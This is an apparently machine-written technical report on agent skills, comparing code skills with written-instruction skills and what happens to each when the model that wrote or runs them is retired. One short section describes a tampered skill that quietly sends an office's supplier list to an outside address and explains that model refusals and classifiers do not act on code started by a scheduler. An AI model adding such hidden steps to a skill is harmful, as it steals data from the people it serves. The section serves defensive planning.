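# Code Skills and Written-Instruction Skills in AI Agents After the Model Is Retired

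## Agent skills, the models that run them, and model retirement

An agent skill is a reusable procedure that an AI agent can load or call on later tasks. The agent consists of a large language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and context and carries out its actions. Skills are stored as files outside the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their main models on servers they control and sell access by the request. But users can copy, edit and share the folders that contain skills, so a skill can outlast both the model that wrote it and the model that ran it.

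A code skill is a program that an ordinary computer can run without calling a language model. An instruction skill is a set of written directions that does nothing until a language model reads and follows it. Many packages contain both, and this report calls them mixed skills. A person or a model can write either kind. The author model is the model that wrote a skill. The interpreter model is the model that reads an instruction skill and carries it out, and a successor model is any model that later takes over that job. A code skill can have an author model but has no interpreter model, and this difference explains most of the effects of a model's withdrawal.

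### What counts as a skill

*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found six meanings of "skill": executable programs, written lessons, SKILL.md packages (folders built around a text file of that name), small sets of added weights, records of past runs, and bare labels for a role. The definition used here excludes added weights because they work only with the particular base model they modify.

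Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 65 papers, give a tighter definition. They write a skill as four components, S = (C, π, T, R):

- C, the applicability condition, is a yes-or-no test on what the agent observes and what its current goal is.
- π, the policy, is the procedure proper. It maps the observations and the history of the run to the next action, or to another skill.
- T, the termination condition, marks the point at which the skill has finished, successfully or not.
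- R, the interface, holds the name, the inputs and the outputs.

An agent needs C to determine when the skill applies, and a larger procedure that calls the skill needs T to determine when to resume. Other software cannot call a skill that lacks R, and a skill that lacks π is only a label. The definition also distinguishes skills from tools, plans and episodic memories. A tool performs one fixed operation and makes no decisions, a plan usually lasts for a single session, and an episodic memory records what happened rather than how to act.

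Jiang and colleagues allow π to be code, prose, a learned controller or a mixture. For model retirement, this choice matters more than the other three components combined.

Fan and Lan (2026), in *Skillware*, treat written instructions as a kind of source text that an agent interprets during a task. They argue that the text's working meaning depends on the model, the task, the context, the tools, the permissions and the state of the system at that moment. Natural language can guide an agent without the fixed grammar and semantics of a programming language, and without producing the same result every time. Fan and Lan therefore distinguish the written file from the behaviour it produces on a given run, and they do not claim that a skill behaves the same way across different agent systems.

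Li's comparison of skill forms grades written lessons as fully portable between models and code libraries as only partly portable, since a new model must be able to call the same runtime (the software that executes the code). These grades reflect whether a different agent can pick the skill up. The order reverses for whether the skill runs when no model is present, because a program needs only its runtime, while a written lesson has no way to run.

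### From Voyager to SKILL.md

Stored procedures predate language models. As Jiang and colleagues recount, the cognitive architectures ACT-R and Soar formalised procedural memory decades ago, and reinforcement learning has long studied "options", reusable stretches of behaviour with their own starting and stopping conditions. The first prominent skill library for a language-model agent belonged to Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft. A curriculum component proposed tasks of increasing difficulty. When the agent completed a new task and verified its own success, the solution became a candidate for the library, from which the agent could retrieve it later. Every entry was a code skill written by a model, but a model still decided which entry to use in the game.

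Little research followed at first. Li's set contains 2 papers from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Much of the growth came after Anthropic launched skills in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the company developed the format while working on Claude Code, a coding agent that handled general work well but often lacked the procedural knowledge of a real business. Within weeks of the launch, developers had published thousands of skills on the code-hosting site GitHub and written loaders for rival agents. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

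By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the Agent Skills format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code. Anthropic counted 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Fan and Lan collected 138,133 distinct SKILL.md files from 20,556 public repositories.

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic gave the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had founded with Block and OpenAI. The foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills* (Jones), describes open licences for the specification and a steering committee drawn from several companies. No single company now controls the format, so the future of a skill file does not depend on the success of the company whose model first ran it. The standard is still young, however. *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the specification did not yet have a version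 number and that Anthropic had proposed versioned releases, a formal process for changes, and security guidelines.

A skill in this format is a folder that must contain a file named SKILL.md. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the file to open with a short block of metadata that includes a name of up to 64 characters and a description of what the skill does and when to use it, in up to 1,024 characters. The author may add a licence, a compatibility note, free-form metadata, and an experimental field listing tools that the skill may use without further approval. The body follows the metadata and is written in Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks), with no restrictions on its content. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates.

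None of these fields is reserved for a model. An author can use the compatibility note to record that a skill needs a certain product, a version of Python or internet access, and could also name a model there. But the author does not have to record which model wrote the skill or which models have run it well. After a model is retired, the folder may therefore hold no record that the skill's wording was tuned for it.

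Agents load a skill in stages, which Anthropic calls progressive disclosure. At startup, the harness puts only the names and descriptions of the installed skills into the model's context, using about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the model selects a skill for the task based on its description, it reads the whole body of SKILL.md, for which the specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens. The scripts, references and assets stay on disk until a step requires them.

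Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this sequence with a skill for handling PDF documents. Claude starts with the user's message and the list of skill descriptions. It runs a shell command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, which refers to a second file about filling in forms. Claude reads that file too, then starts the task. The folder also contains a Python script that extracts a form's fields, and Claude can run it without reading either the script or the PDF into its context. Anthropic's reasons for keeping such steps in code are that sorting a list by generating tokens takes far more computation than running a sorting algorithm, and that many applications need the same result every time.

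With staged loading, a model must first choose an instruction skill from a list, based on a description of a sentence or two, and then follow its full instructions. The skill depends on the model at both steps, and a successor model could differ from its predecessor at either one.

Whether a skill's files are worth keeping appears to depend partly on who wrote them. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. A smaller model with curated skills could outperform a larger model without any. A good skill can therefore have value independent of the model running it, which gives its owner a reason to carry it over to the next model.

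### One task in both forms

As a simple example for comparison, suppose an office pays its suppliers by bank transfer and wants to check each month for invoices it has paid twice.

The code version is a short program. It reads the month's payments from a file and compares every pair. It flags payments i and j when three conditions hold together:

payee(i) = payee(j), amount(i) = amount(j), and |date(i) − date(j)| ≤ 3 days.

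Under the rule, the program flags two transfers of £480 to Harlow Paper on 3 March and 5 March. If the second transfer falls on 7 March, four days after the first, the program does not flag it. It also does not flag a pair if the name in one entry is "Harlow Paper" and in the other "Harlow Paper Ltd", because the names do not match exactly. It does flag two £12 parking charges paid to the same operator on the same day, even if the office had two cars out.

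The instruction version consists of six written steps:

1. Open the file of payments for the month.
2. Group the payments by supplier.
3. Within each group, compare payments of similar size.
4. Judge whether two payments look like duplicates.
5. Write down each suspected pair with a short reason.
6. Save the list for the finance manager.

In the notation of Jiang and colleagues, the two versions can share C (the month has ended and the file has arrived), T (the list exists) and R (a name, a month as input, a list as output), and differ only in π. Step four sets no threshold, so one model may recognize that "Harlow Paper" and "Harlow Paper Ltd" are the same supplier and may pass over the parking charges as two genuine expenses. Another may treat either case differently, and both would be following the instruction as written. The words "similar size" in step three also leave room for interpretation,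 but less.

Neither version is better in every way. The program makes the same mistakes every month, so the office can learn what they are. The written steps may catch duplicates that the rule misses, but the results depend on which model reads them.

### Deprecation and retirement

Deprecation is a provider's notice that it will withdraw a model on a later date. Retirement is the date from which the provider no longer answers requests to that model. People in the industry often use the two terms interchangeably. For example, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation platform Make to its customers, gives 15 June as the day of "deprecation" for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Anthropic deprecated both models on 14 April and retired them on 15 June. Make was still right to warn that any automated workflow that named either model would fail.

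Providers' terms differ slightly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists four states (active, legacy, deprecated and retired). Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model on Anthropic's own service return a "not found" error. OpenAI's deprecations page lists three states, the last of which is "shutdown". OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models. It reserves the right to move faster where safety or compliance requires it.

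Several widely used models reach the end of this process around the turn of the year.

| Model | Notice | Access ends | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| GPT-5 and o3 (OpenAI) | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
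| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 runs for three months, half of OpenAI's stated minimum for generally available models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's full identifier carries the date 29 September 2025, so the model was new when Anthropic launched skills the following month. Fourteen months later, anyone who wrote an instruction skill for it in those first weeks can no longer run the skill on that model through Anthropic's service.

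These retirement dates depend on the platform as well as the model. Anthropic's dates apply to the services it operates itself. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud have their own schedules, so a model may be retired there earlier or remain available after Anthropic retires it.

Google departs further from the pattern. Its *Gemini deprecations* page defines "shutdown" as turning a model off completely and removing its endpoint, the address to which software sends requests. Google shut down the Gemini 2.0 models on 1 June 2026, but for several later models it has redirected requests to other models instead. In its release notes for 8 October 2026, Google announced that it had deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash and that requests naming it now went automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks.

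Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notices, records that Google has also redirected requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, and will redirect requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December. In September Google had said the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice, which it gave on 2 November.

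The two practices have opposite effects on the payments check. If the office's harness names Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's service, a check that runs on 1 December 2026 produces an error and no list, and somebody has to act. This is inconvenient, but the office can tell from the error that the model is gone. If the harness names Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lists keep arriving after 8 October, but a different model performs step four, and the office can easily miss the change. In both cases the old model has retired in the sense used here, because requests sent to its name no longer reach it.

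Software can also change models without any retirement if it requests a model by a moving alias, a name that the provider points at whichever model is current. A pinned version, by contrast, is an identifier, usually containing a date, that always refers to the same model. Google Cloud documents aliases that switch automatically to each new stable release. On the Gemini API, Google pointed the alias "gemini-flash-latest" at Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes "chat-latest" as a name whose underlying model the company will regularly update, and recommends other models for production use.

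A model name without a date can still refer to one fixed version. "claude-sonnet-4-5" was only a shorter name for the dated Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic retired both together. Such details confuse experienced developers. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one of them complained that the company had listed the alias "gpt-4-turbo" for shutdown but not the dated version behind it, so it was unclear whether that version would be shut down too.

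Pinning a model version therefore protects an instruction skill from change only until that version's retirement date. A moving alias avoids the error on that date, but it lets the provider change the model that interprets the skill at any time.

Providers withdraw features as well as models. Anthropic removed the sampling settings from the version of its API (the interface through which other software sends requests) dated 21 October 2026. These settings include "temperature", which adjusts how much a model's output varies from run to run. A harness that still sends them to that version gets an error. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its reusable prompt objects, which are instructions that customers had stored on OpenAI's servers, and advised customers to move the text into their own application code. Instructions stored on a provider's servers depend on the provider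 for both storage and interpretation, while a SKILL.md file on the office's own disk depends on it only for interpretation.

### Fine-tuned models, preserved weights and open weights

Some organisations teach a model a procedure by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples to change its weights. The procedure is then stored in those weights, so there is no skill file to move to another model. Under OpenAI's current schedule, fine-tuned models shut down together with their base models, so a company's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

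In 2023 OpenAI told developers that to keep using fine-tuned versions of its older models after 4 January 2024, they would have to train replacements on newer ones. That option is now closing, because OpenAI has restricted self-serve fine-tuning in steps since May 2026. From 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to create new fine-tuning jobs, and GPT-4.1 shuts down eight days later. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) drew attention to an earlier wave of shutdowns that included six fine-tuned entries, and to sentences left over from 2023 on OpenAI's page that gave the opposite assurance about fine-tuned models. A customer that cannot retrain keeps its training examples, if it saved them, but loses the working procedure, while the office with six written steps still has them.

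Retiring a model ends access to it but need not destroy it. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic pledged to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it still retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in line with the number on offer. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, and Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

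Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to developers. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for every other model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. These exceptions could keep an instruction skill working when its owner cannot find a satisfactory replacement model. But providers decide whether to offer them, so an office can hardly plan its monthly accounts around one.

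An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer can stop hosting it but cannot switch off other people's copies, so it is never retired in the sense used here. Google's Gemma models are open-weight. Google added two Gemma 4 models to the Gemini API in April 2026, and if it removed them, the downloaded copies would still run. An owner who saves the weights, the harness and the instruction skill together can keep the same interpreter for as long as there is hardware to run it and someone to maintain the software. Few offices would go to that trouble for a payments check, though one with a legal duty to reproduce old results might.

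### Three groups of safeguards

Somebody may also want to stop a skill that outlives its model, because it is faulty or because its author meant harm. For example, someone might alter the payments check so that it also sends the office's supplier list to an outside address. The available protections fall into three groups according to where they act.

Model-side safeguards work only when a request passes through a model or its provider. When a model reads the altered instructions, it may refuse to carry out the added step, a classifier (a separate system that screens requests or answers) may block that step, or the provider may ban the account. None of these safeguards applies when the office's computer starts the altered program on a timer, because no request goes to any provider.

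File-side safeguards act on the stored skill. They include scanning it for suspicious content, taking it down from a public site, deleting it, and revoking it, which means telling the places that hold copies that nobody must use it any longer. Anthropic's advice to read every file of a skill from a less trusted source before using it is a manual form of scanning. The update command in GitHub's command-line tool (GitHub, 2026) is also a file-side safeguard. It searches the folders where known agents keep their skills, reads the record of where each skill came from, and checks whether the original has changed. It can replace a bad copy with a corrected one if the copy's owner runs the command and the publisher has made the correction.

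Run-time limits restrict what a skill can access while it runs. A sandbox isolates a process from the rest of the machine, and a permission system allows some actions and blocks others. Jiang and colleagues place both at the execution stage of a skill's life. Standard components for this are beginning to appear. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) accepted Agent Skills and OpenSandbox, a secure-execution project contributed by Alibaba, on the same day. The simplest limit is often a credential. If the office withdraws the password to its payment records, neither the program nor the model following the six steps can read the next month's file.

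## Running a code skill with no model

Retiring a model can affect a code skill only if using the skill involves a request to that model. The payments program sends no such request. Other programs depend on a model because an agent has to start them or because their own code calls one, and an owner may not notice this until the retirement date.

### From trigger to result

The table follows the office's monthly run from start to finish, with repair added because most programs need it eventually.

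| Step | In the payments program | Is a language model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A scheduler starts the run on the first of the month | No |
| Choice of skill | The scheduler's entry names one program | Not here, but usually in an agent's library |
| Inputs | The program works out the file's name from the date | Not here, but usually when requests arrive in ordinary language |
| Language runtime | Python, installed on the office's computer | No |
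| Libraries | Packages of ready-made code that read the file format | No |
| Credentials | A password for the payment records | No |
| Output | A list of suspected pairs, saved in a folder | No, unless a model has to explain it |
| Repair | Someone edits the rule | Not in principle, but often in practice |

A scheduler is an ordinary program that starts other programs at set times, and offices used schedulers long before language models existed. After the scheduler starts the runtime, every step up to the saved list is routine computing. The office may eventually have to update a library or renew the password, but it would have to do that even if the model were still in service. Some harnesses store passwords and pass them to a program when the agent calls it, so an owner who moves such a program out of the harness has to give it its own password.

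Choosing a program is harder when there are many. The office chose once, when it wrote the scheduler entry, but an agent with a large library chooses again at every request and needs a model to do so. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots run by AI agents, describes a system called EmbodiedTool that offers more than a hundred tools, each with a card stating its inputs, its outputs and when to use it. Agents almost always formed a valid call, but they chose the right tool far less often. Selection therefore takes skill, and when the model retires, every function still runs but nothing decides which one to call. Some libraries, including Voyager's, find entries by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A separate model computes the embeddings, and its provider can withdraw that model too.

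Other software can sometimes make this choice instead of the model. Jiang and colleagues define a skill's interface so that an agent, another skill or an external orchestrator (a program that coordinates others) can call it. They also allow the orchestrator to hold the conditions for starting and stopping the skill. An owner who knows when each function should run can write those conditions as rules, and the library then works without a model in the cases the rules cover.

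Without a model, someone also has to prepare the script's inputs. In *GENESIS* (2026), a system for research on 6G mobile networks, the agent decides what to do and when. If a step is fully predictable or improvisation would be unacceptable, the written skill instructs the agent to call a script with arguments in a fixed format. The script needs no model, but the agent has to turn a researcher's aim into those arguments. Without the agent, the researcher would have to learn the format and fill in the values.

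Repairing a code skill takes a programmer, and that programmer is now often a model. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write control programs for five simulated robot tasks. Each model then revised its programs twice, using reports of how they had failed. Claude Opus 5 on its "xhigh" setting, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra all started with success rates of 43 to 45%. After two revisions, Opus 5 reached 74% and Fable 5.1 reached 64%, while GPT-6 Astra reached only 48% and Sonnet 5 only 46%. An owner who chooses a retired model's replacement by comparing first drafts could therefore pick one that is poor at repairs.

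### Cutting off the model

An owner can test whether a code skill works without a model by cutting off access to every model and running the skill. To do this, the owner withdraws the model providers' API keys, blocks the providers' network addresses and stops any model running on the office's own machines. The owner then starts the skill from a scheduler or by hand, using an input whose correct output is already on file, and compares the results. The test should include inputs that cause errors, because the error-handling code may call a model.

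The LOOP Skill Engine, which Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Good to Go*, shows how such a dependence can stay hidden. It handles repeated tasks, such as logging the weather every half hour. An agent does the task once while the engine records each tool call. The engine then replaces the parts that vary, such as the date and the weather report, with placeholders. From then on, a scheduler replays the calls with fresh values, without using a language model.

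The engine checks each recording before accepting it and rejects any that is empty, has an error in its results, never writes a file, or uses a file-editing tool whose effect depends on what the file already contains. After a rejection, the engine goes back to running the task with a language model every time. The user gets results either way, so tasks that run from a recording and tasks that still use a model can look alike for months.

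Wang and colleagues made their recordings with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now retired. The accepted recordings can be replayed without it. If the harness is still set to call that model, however, any task that takes the fallback route would fail, and so would any attempt to make a new recording. One successful replay does not rule out these failures, so the owner has to test every task in the schedule with the model cut off.

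The payments program passes the test, because it produces the same list with or without a model to call.

A function that needs an agent to choose its arguments can pass a test with no model while the service built around it fails. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them* (2026) gives the example of a function that screens financial wallets. In the paper's sample code, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the conversation and returns the function's name and arguments. The harness runs the function as ordinary Python on the local machine, then sends the result back to the model. If the owner cuts off the model, staff can still type in the arguments and get the same screening result, but the service can no longer turn a customer's message into a call. An owner should record the two results separately, since keeping the service going may require only a form for staff to fill in.

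Suppose the office improves its payments program so that it asks a model whether two suppliers with similar names, such as "Harlow Paper" and "Harlow Paper Ltd", are the same company. Without the model, the scheduler still starts the program, but it stops at the first doubtful pair. If the programmer told it to skip pairs when a request fails, it finishes without an error and saves a shorter list, which the office may mistake for a good result. *SIGIL* (2026), a method for turning written skills into programs, similarly leaves decisions about meaning to a model inside the code. Although these scripts are written entirely in code, they are not code skills in the sense used here, because they depend on a provider at run time. Retiring the model stops them or changes their behaviour.

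### What determinism gives and costs

A program is deterministic if the same inputs, in the same environment, always produce the same output. The owner of a deterministic program can save a set of inputs with their correct outputs and rerun the program on those inputs after every change. If a result differs from the saved output, the change caused it.

In *PyRUA-REAL* (2026), coding agents developed programs for a pair of robot arms. While setting up a game of tic-tac-toe, one program rejected a ring that the robot had placed correctly, because it calculated a placement error of 80.6 millimetres against a limit of 25. The agent looked at the camera image and saw five red rings, but the program had counted four because two were touching. The agent corrected the counting code and ran it on the same image with the same limit, and it found five rings, the nearest 5.7 millimetres from the target.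 Before restarting the robot, the agent also ran 50 regression checks, which test whether a change has broken something else. With written instructions, a different result on the second attempt could have come from the edit or from ordinary variation in the model.

Wang and colleagues found the same stability in their recorded skills. In 100 replays of one skill, the number of steps, the tools and the argument names never changed. A replay of the weather task took 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 7.82 seconds when a model ran it. For a task that runs every half hour, they estimate that replay cuts monthly token use from 720,000 to the 1,050 used to make the recording.

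The paper also makes an argument from probability. If a model does a task correctly with probability p on each independent run, the chance that K runs are all correct is pᴷ. If the engine records one run and replays it, the chance is p, provided that a correct recording always replays correctly. With p = 0.99 and K = 100, the chance that every run is correct is about 37% for the model and 99% for the replayed skill.

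Replay does not by itself reduce the expected number of errors. Over 100 runs, the model averages 99 correct. The replayed skill has a 99% chance of getting all 100 right and, if a bad recording gets past the checks, a 1% chance of getting none right, which also averages 99. Replay groups the errors, so that a skill is either right every time or wrong every time. The benefit is that an owner who tests the skill before relying on it can find a bad recording and remove it. Without that test, the skill may repeat the same mistake every half hour.

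The drawback of determinism is that a program does not improve on its own. The original payments program will miss "Harlow Paper Ltd" every month until somebody edits it. A LOOP skill has no branches, so it cannot respond to conditions that did not occur in the recorded run. It also does not check that a tool's output still means what it meant when the run was recorded, and it repeats any clumsy steps from that run every time.

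Programmers can write responses to the failures they foresee into a program. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot that fails to grasp an object, and treats the choice between a response already in the program and another call to a model as a design decision. After the model is retired, only the responses already in the program remain, unless the owner connects a successor.

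### Robot programs that ran frozen

Robots are a demanding test of fixed programs because objects are rarely in quite the same place twice. Qin and colleagues cite the ACE-CaP Team's *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), in which programs written by an AI agent succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on real robots.

In that study, the agent, Claude Opus 5.5, developed a separate program for each of eight tasks on a robot with two arms and three cameras. It could try a program on the robot, test a change in simulation, or ask a person to guide the arms through the task. People could reset the scene up to ten times per task for the agent's own trials. The team then froze the program and ran it 30 times without further changes. The robot plugged in a charger in all 30 trials and plated pieces of chicken in 29. It packed bread successfully in 25, the lowest result of the eight tasks. Average times ranged from just under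 one minute to about two and a quarter minutes.

No coding agent or person took part in these trials, so no language model chose the robot's actions. The programs called the robot's perception and control interfaces throughout, and fixed rules turned each new observation into movements. For example, the arm moved further left when the charger lay further left, rather than repeating the same motion each time.

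A code skill that runs without a coding agent may still use another kind of model, such as a neural network in its perception interface that finds objects in an image. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) describes frozen robot programs that make no language-model calls but locate objects with SAM, a model that outlines the objects in an image. Whether such a program is exposed to a model's retirement depends on where the model runs. SAM is open-weight, so a copy on the robot's own computer keeps working. If the program instead sent its images to a provider's service, the provider could end that service and leave the robot unable to find the charger. An owner who runs the cut-off test on a robot should therefore block outside services first, and stop local vision models only to learn whether the program needs them.

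In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested frozen programs on four robots. They built a simulation of each task from one real demonstration, and Claude Opus 5.5 improved the code there. The programs then ran on the real robots with no language-model calls and succeeded in 223 of 280 trials. The three robots with fixed bases succeeded in 210 of 240. The fourth, a humanoid, succeeded in only 13 of 40, although its programs had succeeded 84% of the time on the same tasks in simulation. The humanoid's balance controller shifts its base whenever the arms move. The frozen programs do not compensate for that, so they keep reaching for the wrong place, though a person watching might see the problem within a few attempts.

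Sun and colleagues also ran the first robot's finished programs unchanged on other robots in simulation. Five of the eight programs worked on a robot with similar arms. On a robot with a different reach, none worked until an agent revised them. A saved program can therefore still run after the model that wrote it is retired, but only on machines similar enough to the one it was written for.

For seven of eight real tasks in *PyRUA-REAL*, the agents produced programs that run without language-model calls. Success rates during development were 92% to 100%, but they combine attempts by successive versions, so they do not measure the reliability of any one frozen program. The speed advantage is clearer. The saved program took about 3 minutes to stack five blocks and reset them, while an agent that wrote its code during the task took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of thinking.

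The eighth task was plugging in an Ethernet cable, which requires precise alignment and contact. The scripted version failed in all four recorded attempts. A version in which GPT-6 Astra made decisions between programmed movements succeeded in 10 of 17. If OpenAI retired that model, the other seven programs would still work, but the cable task would need a successor model or a better program.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much success rates fall when the model decides everything in advance. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra worked on five simulated tasks with a fixed set of robot tools. In one condition, the model inspected the scene, wrote a single program that could branch on the tools' results, and took no further part. This succeeded in 12 of 50 episodes, compared with 28 of 50 when the model chose each next tool after seeing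 the result of the last one.

| Study and condition | Language model during the run | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| *ACE-CaP-0*, eight real tasks | None | 221 of 240 |
| Sun and colleagues, real tasks on four robots | None | 223 of 280 |
| *PyRUA-REAL*, real Ethernet cable, scripted | None | 0 of 4 |
| *PyRUA-REAL*, real Ethernet cable, assisted | GPT-6 Astra between movements | 10 of 17 |
| Ge and colleagues, simulated, program written in advance | None | 12 of 50 |
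| Ge and colleagues, simulated, decision after each tool call | Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra | 28 of 50 |

The tasks and robots differ too much to rank these systems, but practice probably explains much of the gap between 12 in 50 and 221 in 240. The programs in Ge and colleagues' comparison were first attempts, written after a look at the scene. Similarly, in Sun and colleagues' simulations, first attempts succeeded 27% of the time, while programs revised through repeated failures reached 97%.

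Practice has to resemble the real job, though. In one *ACE-CaP-0* experiment, the agent refined its charger program entirely in simulation, where the images were cleaner and the depth readings lacked the real sensor's blind regions at close range. On the robot, the frozen program failed to grasp the plug, so it never completed the task. When the agent could move between the robot and the simulator during development, its program succeeded every time. An owner who wants a code skill to outlast the model that wrote it therefore has good reason to test it under real conditions while that model, or another capable repairer, is still available to fix any faults.

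## Running written instructions on a successor model

An instruction skill can never pass the cut-off test, so when the model that interprets it is retired, the owner has to connect another model. The same file may then have a different effect, and the owner can't learn what changed by rereading the file.

### How a model carries out written steps

*SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents work in a loop. The model reasons about its task and issues a tool call, for example to read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the call and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model treats the task as done. Most harnesses only add a skill's text to the model's context, so nothing forces the model to follow it.

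The office's first written step, "Open the file of payments for the month", does not name the file, so the model has to find it. The model also chooses a tool to read the file and stops when it judges the list complete. Whoever wrote the payments program made these choices once, but an interpreter model makes them again every month, along with the judgements in steps three and four.

The result depends on the written instructions, the model, the harness and the environment. Retirement directly changes only the model, but an owner who moves to another provider may have to change the harness too.

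Even a capable model does not always follow a skill. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, compared 528 matched sets of runs, mostly on command-line tasks. In each set, an agent attempted the same task without help, with cleaned-up records of earlier runs, and with a skill distilled from those records. A language model labelled the agent as having misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the runs with a skill. Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with a skill and 59.1% without help, a gap small enough to be chance.

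The labels also suggest that skills help mainly by giving the agent a usable procedure, such as an order of steps or a plan for checking the result. This was the main contribution in 65.7% of the runs with a skill, while a fact the agent lacked was the main contribution in only 4.5%. A successor that already orders its work well may therefore gain little from a skill, even one its predecessor relied on heavily.

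### Choosing the skill from its description

A successor model has to select a skill before it can follow the instructions. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports automated checks on 138,133 public SKILL.md files and found that 67.0% had a fault in the information agents use for selection. In 52.3%, the description did not say when to use the skill. A model that has learned to cope with vague descriptions may still select such a skill reliably, but the skill's owner cannot assume that the next model will.

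Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on 20,000 skills with a simple word-matching search. With queries built from each skill's metadata, the right skill came first 88.5% of the time if its description had no such fault and 82.6% if it did. Commercial harnesses usually let a model choose the skill, so the gap there could be larger or smaller.

The same checks look for model names in the instructions and for calls to tools that exist on only one platform, both of which can cause trouble after a move. Zhang and colleagues found at least one defect in 91.8% of the files. They scanned the text without running the skills on different models, so this figure is not a failure rate. Some of the defects are also minor. The second most common, found in 44.3% of files, was a heading that merely repeated the skill's name.

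Models differ in how well they choose skills. Jiang, Huang and colleagues gave two agents lists of 100 skills with similar descriptions and asked which ones they would use. On average, 55.4% of the skills Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose were right for the task, compared with 31.9% for GPT-5.4. Each model ran in its own company's harness, which may explain part of the difference. Agents could sometimes succeed even after choosing a wrong skill. In a separate test in which agents carried out the tasks, enlarging the library from 5 skills to 100 cut the share of correct skills among those they used from 29.6% to 3.3%. Task success barely changed, perhaps because some related skills were good enough.

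### Small lapses over many steps

A model can choose the right skill and still get one of its steps wrong. If it follows each of n steps correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability pⁿ, the same formula as for repeated runs.

| Steps in the skill | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

These figures are calculated, not measured on any model. An owner who watches a successor perform only single steps can misjudge it, because a difference of four percentage points per step would be hard to notice. Over ten steps, it is the difference between a skill that usually works and one that fails four times in ten.

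Real runs depart from the formula partly because models often notice and fix their own mistakes. If a model fixes a share r of its mistakes, its effective probability of getting a step right rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that is 0.99. A successor that makes more mistakes than its predecessor can do as well if it is better at checking its work.

Lapses also tend to occur together. A model that misreads "Group the payments by supplier" will probably carry the mistake through every later step, and may repeat it every month. The office would then see a consistent fault, much like a bug in a program.

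### Skills that lowered scores

A skill can also make a model perform worse than it would with no skill. Chen, Xia and colleagues tested eight models in three harnesses on tasks such as data analysis and document creation, running each task with and without a skill. Adding the skill lowered the score on 15% of tasks. The share was 7% for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the test, and 25% for the much smaller Qwen3-30B. The score did not change on another 17% of tasks, excluding those on which the model already had full marks. On 87% of tasks, at least one model gained nothing.

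One skill for making slide presentations recommends PptxGenJS, a JavaScript library. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 100 with the skill. Devstral Small, a smaller model, mistook the library for a command-line program and kept issuing commands that could not work. The skill had led it away from a method it could handle, since without the skill it used a Python library and scored 95.

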